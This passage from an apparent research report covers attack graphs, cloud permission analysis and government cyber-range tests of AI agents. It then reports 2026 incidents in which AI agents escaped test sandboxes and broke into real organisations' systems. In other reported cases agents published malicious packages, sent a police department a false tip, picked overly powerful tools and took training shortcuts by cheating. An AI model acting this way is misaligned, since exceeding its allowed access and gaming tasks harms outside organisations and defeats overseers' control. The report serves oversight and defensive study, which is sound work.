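Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, although several usually apply to a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why Zelkova's results for separate policies can't simply be combined. Suppose a company lets a partner company read its photographs without naming any of the partner's staff, and the partner passes this permission to an employee, Ace. The first company's policy doesn't mention Ace, so Zelkova would report that it gives Ace no access. But AWS would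 let Ace read the photographs, because the partner has delegated its access.

A newer program deals with this by querying Zelkova about the partner as well as about Ace. Barnett and colleagues compared its answers with those of Amazon's real authorisation software in about 1,500 test cases, and they always matched. The tests also revealed two unusual cases that Amazon's public documentation did not explain correctly. Amazon's own teams send the program about two million requests a week. In a sample of one million, it solved 99% within 349 milliseconds.

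The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably more than the problem needs. The speakers built their own simplified version, which also uses an SMT solver. Their objection may be fair for short policies, but the course-folder example shows how easily a person can overlook what even a two-statement policy allows.

### What the policy tools leave out

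For its first five years, Access Analyzer mainly checked for access from outside a "zone of trust" that the customer chooses, such as the whole organisation. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that this external analysis treats any sharing within the zone as safe. It would therefore not report a build service that reads the same company's records. In June 2025, AWS announced a separate analysis that lists which users and roles inside an organisation can reach resources the customer selects (AWS, 2025). AWS says the new analysis covers two storage and database services and its managed relational databases.

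This internal analysis can't produce results for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. Heat-ray's organisation, with 91,563 accounts, would have been too large. A third analysis reports permissions that nobody has used for a chosen number of days, but it doesn't cover roles that belong to Amazon's services.

| Question | What answers it |
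|---|---|
| Can anyone outside the organisation reach this store? | Access Analyzer's external findings |
| Which users and roles inside can reach it? | Access Analyzer's internal findings |
| Which permissions has nobody used recently? | Access Analyzer's unused-access findings |
| What could a principal reach through a series of permitted changes? | A search over several steps, such as Shevrin and Margalit's |

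Attack graphs address the last question. Shevrin and Margalit note that Zelkova and similar tools analyse an organisation's existing permissions but don't work out how a principal could use one permission to acquire another. If the invented company kept its records on AWS, the internal analysis could list the build service among the principals with access. It wouldn't list the agent, because the agent never requests the records itself. To see that the agent can reach the records, a reader of the list would have to know that it can direct the build service.

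A search over several steps might also miss the agent's path. The system where the developers keep their code usually controls who can edit a build script, and the cloud provider has no record of that permission. An analysis of cloud permissions alone would therefore leave out the step of editing the script. Finding the path would require combining the permissions from both systems.

### Paths that exist and paths that people take

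These studies give good evidence that unintended access paths are common in large organisations and that finding them takes little computing power. They give much less evidence about how often anyone follows one. Dunagan and colleagues showed in 2009 that a snowball attack could start from almost any machine in the organisation they studied, but they knew of no such attack on the internal network of a large enterprise. The organisation had apparently worked for years with many dangerous paths in its graph.

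Breach statistics don't fill this gap. Ngo cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that about 90% of the breaches it investigates involve Active Directory. But the estimate covers only breached organisations that hired Mandiant, and it doesn't separate misused permissions from other attacks on Active Directory. The Capital One breach shows that a path of permissions can lead to a disaster, but we can't estimate how often this happens from a single case.

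Access logs can show that the build service read the key on Tuesday, but the service reads the key on most days. Unless the company also records who changed the script and what the service did with the key, a build that copied customer records for the agent could look like any other build.

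## Controlled tests of AI agents on simulated networks

It is hard to tell how often anyone uses an unintended access path in a working organisation, but researchers can record everything an AI agent does on a simulated network, then reset the network and repeat the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has published several such tests on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges.

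### A network with a known path

AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the range as having about 20 machines in four subnetworks, with weaknesses that the designers arranged into a 32-step chain. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain. The agent starts with access to the network and instructions to attack.

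No model completed the chain until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the chain in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

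Over a chain this long, a small improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that finished three times in ten would have about a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and one that finished six times in ten would have about 98.4%. The real steps vary in difficulty, and agents tend to get stuck at particular ones. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a stall could mean the model can't perform the next step or can't sustain a long task.

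The range was also easier than a real network in some ways, because it had no active defenders or defensive software and the agent was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how it would do against a well-defended one.

An attack-graph program could also have found the chain in The Last Ones if someone had given it the designers' 32 steps. The range therefore tests whether an agent can discover and follow a path that the range's designers already know.

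### A network with no planted path

Nobody deliberately left a way into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. The range took five months to design, build and secure. The journalist Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning that people had thought through how an attacker might get in.

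Two OpenAI models nevertheless broke in every time they completed a run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which rules out luck as the main explanation. It still might not succeed every time, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty.

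Some of the paths may have combined steps the designers knew about in ways they had not foreseen, and a thorough attack graph could have shown those paths. But the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which Constantin reports AISI had not seen on its ranges before. So at least some of the paths probably included steps the designers had not foreseen, and a graph built only from the steps they knew about would not have contained them.

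Three conditions limit how far the result applies to real networks. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might have refused the task. The network had no active defenders. A setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, which makes Zero Energy weaker evidence about the network as designed, although real networks contain setup errors too. An attack graph based only on the design would have shown the agent starting with fewer permissions than it had.

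The lack of defenders may matter a great deal. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, which in security usually means avoiding detection, the scores were 52% and 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy had strong security controls as well, but the two organisations tested different systems, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

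AISI has also tried models on a staging copy of its own research platform, a version for testing changes before they reach users. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to search the cloud environment for wrong settings. They found a previously unnoticed one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Shevrin and Margalit's program looks for this kind of permission mistake, which in this case was in a system built for actual use.

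### Knowledge, cost and giving up

The agents on these ranges had to discover what they needed as they went, like the intruder in the POMDP models.

Shmaryahu and colleagues objected that planners with full knowledge of the network show routes a real intruder might never find. Zero Energy weakens this objection, because GPT-6.2 Astra found a route in every run although nobody had planted one. But the objection was also that an intruder who searches blindly will set off alarms. Clumsy searching has no consequences on an undefended range, so the objection may still hold on a monitored network.

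Costs affect when an intruder should stop. In the example from Sarraute and colleagues, each action cost a tenth of the prize, so an attack with a 5% chance of success wasn't worth trying. If the prize is instead worth $10,000 and a full run by an agent costs $168, the run is worth paying for if its chance of success is above 1.7%. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429, the chance would have to be above 4.3%. These calculations leave out the losses from being caught, which could be far larger than the computing bill.

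An agent working for a company doesn't pay for its own computing time, so it may have no reason to stop until it reaches a limit someone set. AISI stopped each run on The Last Ones after 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It found that models were still making progress as they approached that limit and would probably have gone further with a higher one, so a run may have failed only because the limit was too low.

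Repeated attempts can also help. The first version of Mythos Preview completed the chain in three of ten attempts on the same network, so the difference between its runs came largely from its own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so a few more runs would probably have achieved little, but the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

A graph that omits steps the current model can't perform may therefore be wrong as soon as the organisation replaces the model. Cheaper models also catch up with more expensive ones. AISI found that the leading downloadable models performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

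### Language models with a planner

A classical planner follows its listed steps reliably but can't read an unfamiliar error message or write a command. A language model can do both, but it may forget what it has learned or abandon a plan halfway through. Early language-model systems such as PentestGPT, published in 2024, suggested commands that a person had to run.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, tested whether adding a planner helps AI agents. They randomly selected 120 small systems from Vulhub, a public collection of software with known weaknesses, and removed labels that might have let a model recognise them. They then checked by hand which of eleven milestones each agent reached, from listing the services on a target to obtaining private data.

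Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, was by far the best of the existing systems. Most of the others rarely got beyond finding a possible method of attack. Wang and colleagues then built CheckMate, in which a planner records known facts and works out which actions are possible. A language model chooses one, carries it out, and turns any unpredictable results into new facts for the planner. CheckMate gained an ordinary user's control of the target in 88% of attempts, and its success rate was more than 20% higher than Claude Code's.

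The researchers compared cost and time on 20 tasks that both systems could solve. They also measured consistency by running each task three times.

| | Claude Code alone | CheckMate |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per task | About $1.45 | $0.68 |
| Average time per task | About 17 minutes | 7.75 minutes |
| Tasks solved in all three attempts | 75% | 100% |

CheckMate's costs and times also varied much less between attempts. One would expect this if much of Claude Code's inconsistency came from choosing its next action badly, since CheckMate's planner makes some of those choices.

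CheckMate had another advantage, because people had written instructions in advance for each of its listed actions, including which tool to use. To test other kinds of help, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Code a searchable library of more than 14,000 specialised tools and templates. In a separate version, it kept a structured plan in a file. Both can make an agent more efficient, but neither helped as much as CheckMate. The comparison doesn't separate the planner's effect from that of the prepared instructions, because a library that the agent must search is less useful than instructions already matched to the task.

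CheckMate also shares two features with older attack graphs. Its published procedure is monotonic, meaning that it adds facts but never removes them. If it runs out of listed actions before reaching the goal, it reports that the task is unsolvable. On a network like Zero Energy, a planner using the designers' list of actions might have reported the task as unsolvable, while an agent working alone kept going and found a way in.

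The language model in this comparison is also out of date. AISI estimates that Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Under the same limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. A planner may help a model that strong much less with long tasks, although it could still make the work cheaper.

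*AEGIS* (2026) reports that most earlier evaluations of language-model attack tools used single machines, simple networks or narrow problems. Its own trial used part of a large defence exercise, with 41 servers and desktop computers and five network devices. *AEGIS* also notes that traditional planners need someone to prepare their list of attacks, while language-model agents can search for others. On a large network, this difference could matter more than the planner's efficiency.

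### With and without an attack graph

Some researchers have tested whether language models need an explicit graph. *EAIR* (2026) examines the risks that arise when several AI agents work together in a company. In one experiment, an auditing agent reviewed records of 100 runs in which the researchers had planted problems. It reviewed each record three times, once with a detailed graph of how the agents had interacted, once with a graph showing only the connections, and once with no graph.

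The auditor found the planted kinds of problem under all three conditions, but the graph changed how it worked. When it had only the connections, it queried the graph 567 times, and when it had no graph, it relied on its other tools. The auditor was reviewing completed runs, so the records contained the evidence it needed. A graph might help more when someone checks permissions before deployment, because no such records exist yet.

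*Structured but Fragile* (2026) found that leading models could choose sensible sets of defences from a description of the threat and a list of available controls, without seeing an attack graph. The researchers also asked four of the models to reconstruct seven attack graphs, to test whether they had worked out the attacker's likely route. Each of the task's four versions gave less background information than the last, but all of them included the exact number of nodes and links in the real graph. An analyst mapping an unfamiliar network would not have these counts, which might be a strong hint that a path is missing.

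The choice of model also matters. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares graphs of security exercises made by language models with graphs made by human experts. For one exercise, GPT-4o's graph had four nodes and left out key elements, while Claude Sonnet 4's had eight and included failed attempts. Both models are now old, and the comparison judges how well a graph describes an exercise, which is easier than predicting a path that nobody has taken.

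Researchers also use attack graphs to evaluate an agent's work. For *Incalmo* (2025), they drew a reference graph for each test network by hand and wrote a minimal series of commands that would complete the attack. They then compared the agents' commands with this solution to find where earlier systems had failed. They counted a task as irrelevant if the solution included no command of that kind on that machine.

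This is a reasonable way to diagnose failures when the designers know every route. But it could label an agent's most important steps irrelevant if the agent found a different route. Nobody could apply this method in advance to a network like Zero Energy, because its designers had no route to put in the reference graph.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

AISI's ranges measure how well agents can break into systems when instructed to. They don't measure how often an agent with an ordinary job would look for a way into a system nobody asked it to enter, though an agent that ignores the limits of the exercise can give a hint. In one set of 122 runs with seven models, AISI found that some agents had acted outside the test environment.

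To measure inclination, a researcher has to give the agent a legitimate task and leave an unpermitted shortcut open. At the invented company, a researcher could run two tests on a copy of the build system. In the first, the researcher tells the agent to reach the customer records. In the second, the researcher tells it to repair a failed build and leaves the path to the records open. An agent that reaches the records only in the first test is able to reach them but, at least in this situation, not inclined to do so when given another task.

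The second test means little without the first, because an agent that never noticed the path would get the same perfect score as one that noticed it and left it alone. Even if this agent missed the path, the next model might notice it. The task also has to give the agent a reason to use the path. If the agent can easily repair the build without the records, its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do when the permitted method fails.

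Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. No real systems were involved. A supply-chain attack changes software that other people will later run, just as the agent in the build-script example could change what the build service runs. The 29.2% is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because it depends on the task, the instructions and the opportunities in each simulation. An agent asked to repair a build may behave very differently.

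Low rates are also difficult to measure. If an agent takes the shortcut in none of 100 test runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, since an agent with that rate would complete 100 runs without taking it roughly one time in twenty. Over 10,000 similar tasks, a 3% rate would mean about 300 incidents. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 runs without an incident, and it would need to repeat them whenever it changed the model. Removing the build service's access to the key would block the known path however likely the agent was to try it.

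## Reports of AI agents reaching systems they were not meant to reach

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported that AI agents had broken into real computer systems, or acted on real websites, in ways nobody intended. Most of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told to break into something, but they went beyond the systems the testers had in mind. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the public versions of these models from carrying out attacks.

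### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to obtain a secret called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, in an isolated virtual computer called a sandbox. The agents could get software from an internal package service, which had its own internet connection for downloading it.

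The agents exploited flaws in the package service to reach the internet, then used exposed logins and other flaws to get into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

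The agents were looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In many cases, the agents already had the correct flag, but they had read about the test online and believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

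### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents, and Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth, from January. In all four, an agent had to retrieve a flag from a fictional organisation's computer. According to its instructions, the agent was in a simulation with no internet access. But the internet connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other.

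The agents entered real organisations' systems through this connection, mostly with basic techniques such as using weak passwords. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Runs | Problem with the task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It accidentally cut off its target, then tried eight times to end the task but couldn't | It gained administrator access to an outside organisation's machine |
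| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It couldn't find the flag on its fictional target | It downloaded user records from a real company with nearly the same name |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | There may have been no solution within the exercise | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | The test system shut down its target after 24 hours | It broke into an outside organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |

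### AISI's incident

AISI found its incident on 28 July, while comparing two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents' task was to solve a range, and that AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools. AISI expected them to attack only the range, but had not told them to leave real people and organisations alone.

The agents used their permitted internet access to reach public websites and their users. In 10 of 122 runs, they took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

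### Actions on ordinary websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) covers milder cases from a variety of tasks, both in tests and in Anthropic's everyday use of Claude. Claude was expected to respect the websites' own restrictions, stay within the limits of its web tool, and not submit sensitive forms on real sites.

Claude crossed these boundaries by using open forms, exploiting a basic software flaw and working around restrictions. In some cases it reached data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false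 tip about a homicide. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Would an attack graph have contained these steps?

The steps in these incidents fall into roughly four kinds. This classification is an interpretation of the published accounts and doesn't come from the organisations. The judgments about what an attack graph would have contained are also interpretations, since none of the accounts describes one.

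| Kind of step | Example | Would a graph drawn from the records of the day have contained it? |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted connection put to another use | OpenAI's agents left one another messages in the package service | The connection, yes; the new use, only if someone had described it broadly enough |
| A login exposed elsewhere | Agents found 14 Hugging Face users' logins in a public dataset | Not the particular logins |
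| A previously unknown flaw | Agents exploited new flaws in the package service and at Hugging Face | No |
| A misconfigured boundary | The machines in Irregular's tests could reach the internet | Only if someone had drawn it from the live network settings |

OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the package service, so they did not have to exploit a software flaw to start leaving messages there. An analyst using Parisel's method could have found this message board only by recording that agents could write to the service as well as download software from it.

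AISI also knew its agents had internet access, because it had chosen to provide it. But an attack graph can't usefully list everyone on the internet, so it would have needed a general step in which an agent persuades a person to do something. Planners can represent steps between people, as Boddy and colleagues' work on insiders showed, but someone has to think to include those steps.

The police tip shows a different limit of attack graphs. Anyone could fill in the form, so Claude didn't gain access to anything the police had tried to protect. A graph of what an agent can reach would include the form, but nothing in the graph would suggest that it was a concern.

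The exposed logins belonged to Hugging Face's users, so OpenAI had no reason to list them in its inventory. But its logs recorded that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had found and used six other exposed Hugging Face logins. An analyst who had seen those logs could have added a general step to the attack graph, in which an agent with internet access finds a working login for an outside service. Lippmann and Ingols preferred crude steps like this.

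Hugging Face was in a better position to map the agents' next steps. Its servers held credentials for other parts of its network, which let the agents move from one system to another. These credentials are like the stored logins in Heat-ray's graph, and a company can in principle collect them from its own machines.

Nobody could have listed the flaws in the package service before the agents found them, but it was on record that the agents could send requests to the service and that the service could reach the internet. The only missing fact was that an agent could direct the service, much as the agent in the build-script example can direct the build service.

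Whether an attack graph includes a path depends heavily on how someone describes the steps, as OpenAI's response in early July shows. Agents had reached the internet through the package service in May. After they caused an outage, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got out again through a different flaw in the same service. A graph that listed flaws one by one would have shown the path closed on 7 July, but the path would have stayed open throughout in a graph that assumed an agent might control any service it can send requests to.

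In June, that assumption would have raised the same alarm about every other service the agents could use, because we did not yet know which one mattered. The agents also later used a publicly known flaw inside OpenAI's network, which an up-to-date scan could have added to the graph.

**Misconfigured boundaries.** A graph drawn from the description of Irregular's tests would have shown no path to the internet, because the description was wrong. Inaccurate input also spoiled MulVAL's predictions in the Swedish exercise, where weaknesses were missing. A graph drawn from the live network settings could have shown the connection, but checking only the agent's own machine might not have been enough, because the internal research model had no direct connection and reached the internet through the machines it had been told to attack.

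Some steps don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. The weak passwords in Anthropic's incidents, for example, were ordinary weaknesses that the affected organisations could have found with a scanner, but Anthropic had no records of them. Missing records were a problem for whole paths as well as single steps. OpenAI warns that agents can "combine vulnerabilities, credentials, and permissions into attack paths", as Phillips and Swiler in 1998 expected human intruders to do. The path to Hugging Face crossed several organisations, and none of them had the records to draw all of it.

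### Why the counts don't give a rate

Anthropic and AISI published the number of runs or transcripts they searched, so it is tempting to calculate how often agents do this.

| Search | Runs or transcripts | Runs with an incident | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 | 6 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, September | About 481 million | 7 | About 1 in 69 million |
| AISI | 122 | 10 | About 1 in 12 |

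The highest of these proportions is more than five million times the lowest, mostly because the searches covered different things. The July search covered runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The September search was deliberately much wider and included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Many of the agents in those runs probably had no reason to attack anything and no way to reach a target. Including them lowers the proportion but doesn't show that any agent behaved better.

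The counts of incidents are uncertain too. The July search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the one from January. In September, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts picked out by an automated scan, so the count would leave out any incident that either the scan or Claude missed. Anthropic also counted only serious cases. It reported no others "of similar or worse severity", and published the milder ones a month later.

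The runs were not independent either. All four Opus 4.7 runs were attempts at the same test and attacked the same company, and one of AISI's agents left public instructions that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of AISI's ten problem runs. Nine out of 43 runs is 21%, but the 43 runs can't be treated as independent trials.

Deployed agents usually have different tasks and more safeguards. Anthropic believes the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. That is plausible, but its simulations give some reason for caution. In one set of ordinary programming and data tasks, an agent could finish only by testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. These figures don't show how often deployed agents would do this,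 because nobody knows how often real users set such tasks.

### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation for Anthropic's incidents is misconfiguration. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. Stan (2026) takes a similar view in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, writing that the environment accidentally misled the model.

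By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this as a full explanation. Its researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from just before it committed to publishing the package and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went beyond the exercise about as often as before. It abandoned its original way of publishing the package only when a message told it outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet.

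Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays, it interacted with the company's site 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Unclear instructions were therefore an important cause in that case, while Mythos 5 needed much stronger evidence before it would stop.

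Misconfiguration is also a weaker explanation for the other incidents. AISI opened the internet connection on purpose, and OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary that OpenAI was trying to enforce.

Blocked or impossible tasks appear in nearly all the reports. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the range had no permitted solution.

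Anthropic tested this explanation by replaying the internal research model's run with an added instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the test was broken. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replays started later, after the model had begun to investigate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. Giving the model this option early seems to have helped a great deal. But some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the information they needed to solve the range properly, so blocked tasks can't be the whole cause.

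Training may explain why the agents looked for forbidden routes instead of stopping. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original program was stored, copied the program, and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of the training runs that produced the model that led the Hugging Face break-in.

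That is only a correlation, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could complete by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's regular models never did. The experiment shows that rewarding shortcuts can produce this behaviour, but not how much such rewards contributed to the real incidents, because the researchers deliberately concentrated flaws that are much rarer in normal training. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

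Better search was clearly necessary for the Hugging Face break-in, since the agents had to discover new flaws and connect them. It was much less important in Anthropic's incidents, where weak passwords were often enough. More capable models also do not always behave worse. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer and more capable Mythos 5.1. Even the lower figure is worrying, although Mythos 5.1 took such actions only in runs where it said, correctly, that it was in a simulation.

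These explanations are mostly compatible. Misconfiguration and skilful search determine which paths an agent can find and use, while training and blocked tasks affect whether it keeps trying. The evidence is strongest for blocked tasks, because the pattern appears across organisations and Anthropic could change the model's behaviour by offering it a way out of the task.

### Who investigated

OpenAI and Anthropic both investigated their own models, and each has an interest in how the public understands the results. Anthropic changed its view between July and September and openly corrected its first account, which shows how much an early account can leave out. News reports mostly rely on the companies' accounts, so they add little independent evidence about what the agents did.

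OpenAI had received the most outside scrutiny by the end of August. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, reviewed the models' behaviour and published their own report. JFrog, which develops the package service, reproduced the flaws. Hugging Face had investigated the break-in from its side before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

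Irregular helped Anthropic with its first review, but Irregular had built the tests in question. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gave METR access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. Anthropic also published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run so that other researchers could check its analysis. AISI was outside the companies whose models it tested, but it was investigating its own decision to allow internet access. As of its August report, AISI and METR were still working out what an independent review would cover.

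## Using graphs to check an AI agent's reach before deployment

In the 2026 incidents, investigators pieced the paths together after agents had taken them. Since 2025, several research groups have published ways to compute an agent's possible paths in advance. Some methods examine the permissions an organisation grants, others the links between agents, and others the agent's own source code. None of the methods below covers all three.

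### The check, applied to the build script

To check an agent's reach, someone lists its tools, permissions, data sources and links to other agents, then lists what it must not be able to reach. A program computes everything the agent could reach, and someone compares the result with the second list. Parisel divides this procedure into seven steps. The first four record the organisation's resources, rules and limits. The last three compute the links, build the graph and compare it with the rules. The organisation repeats these three whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change.

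An agent's reach has to include what it can get other programs to do. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause the surrounding systems to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. By this definition, the agent at the build-script company can read the customer records, even though only the build service opens the store that holds them.

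An analyst at the company would need to look in three places to list the facts behind that path:

| Where the analyst looks | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|
| The system where developers keep their code | The agent may edit the build script |
| The build service's settings | The service runs whatever the script contains |
| The cloud provider's permissions | The service can read the key, and the key opens the records store |

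The analyst then writes down that the agent must not reach the customer records or the payroll system. The program finds a path to the records but none to payroll. The company replaces the service's key with one that opens only dummy records, and a second run finds no path to either the customer records or payroll.

A build service with more access than it needs would not be unusual. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 workflows on GitHub, a service where developers keep code. These workflows are automated jobs, many of which build or test software.

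Suppose the company later deploys a support agent to answer customers' questions. This agent can read customer records, and it also reads the release notes, which the coding agent writes. If the support agent treats something in the notes as an instruction, the coding agent has a new path to the records, although nobody has changed its permissions. The company would miss this path if it repeated the check only when someone changed the coding agent.

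### Calls that pass one at a time

Many systems check an agent's permissions each time it makes a tool call. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes semantic privilege escalation, which such checks can't catch. An agent makes a series of permitted calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise. The agent doesn't need to exploit a software flaw to do this.

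For example, the support agent is allowed to read customer records and to post updates on the company's public status page. If it puts the contents of a record in a post, it has published private data using two permitted calls. To prevent this, the check on the second call would have to take the first into account. Parkinson and colleagues describe a similar reported case in which an instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. They point out that the danger came from the combination of things the agent could access, not from any single call.

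The build-script path is even harder to catch this way. The coding agent makes only one call, to edit the script, and the build service does the rest with its own permissions. Even a check of the agent's full call history would turn up only an ordinary edit. A graph can show the path because it includes the service's steps as well as the agent's.

Chu's definition depends on what people meant to authorise, so someone has to write that down. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use a stricter standard, under which any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's task counts as escalation, even a single unnecessary call. But they acknowledge that the minimum is often unknown in advance, which makes this standard hard to apply before deployment. A company can instead write a list of forbidden resources, although this is a cruder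 standard.

Ji and colleagues also assume that agents don't escalate their privileges unless hostile outside input prompts them to. This assumption keeps their problem manageable, but relying on it would be risky for a company. In one test described in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a small model had to enrol a student on a course. The ordinary tool it chose was temporarily unavailable, so it switched to an administrative tool that bypassed the usual restrictions, although it had other ordinary tools to try. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which six of eleven models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also pursuing their assigned task, not following an attacker's instructions. A graph should therefore include steps that an agent might take on its own, as well as those an attacker might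 induce.

### ATAG and groups of agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, the program that works out an intruder's access from facts and rules, to cover applications made of several AI agents. The new facts record which agent receives the user's request, which one produces the final result, which tools each agent has, and which outside services it interacts with. They also record whether agents pass information to one another directly, through temporary memory, or through memory that lasts between runs.

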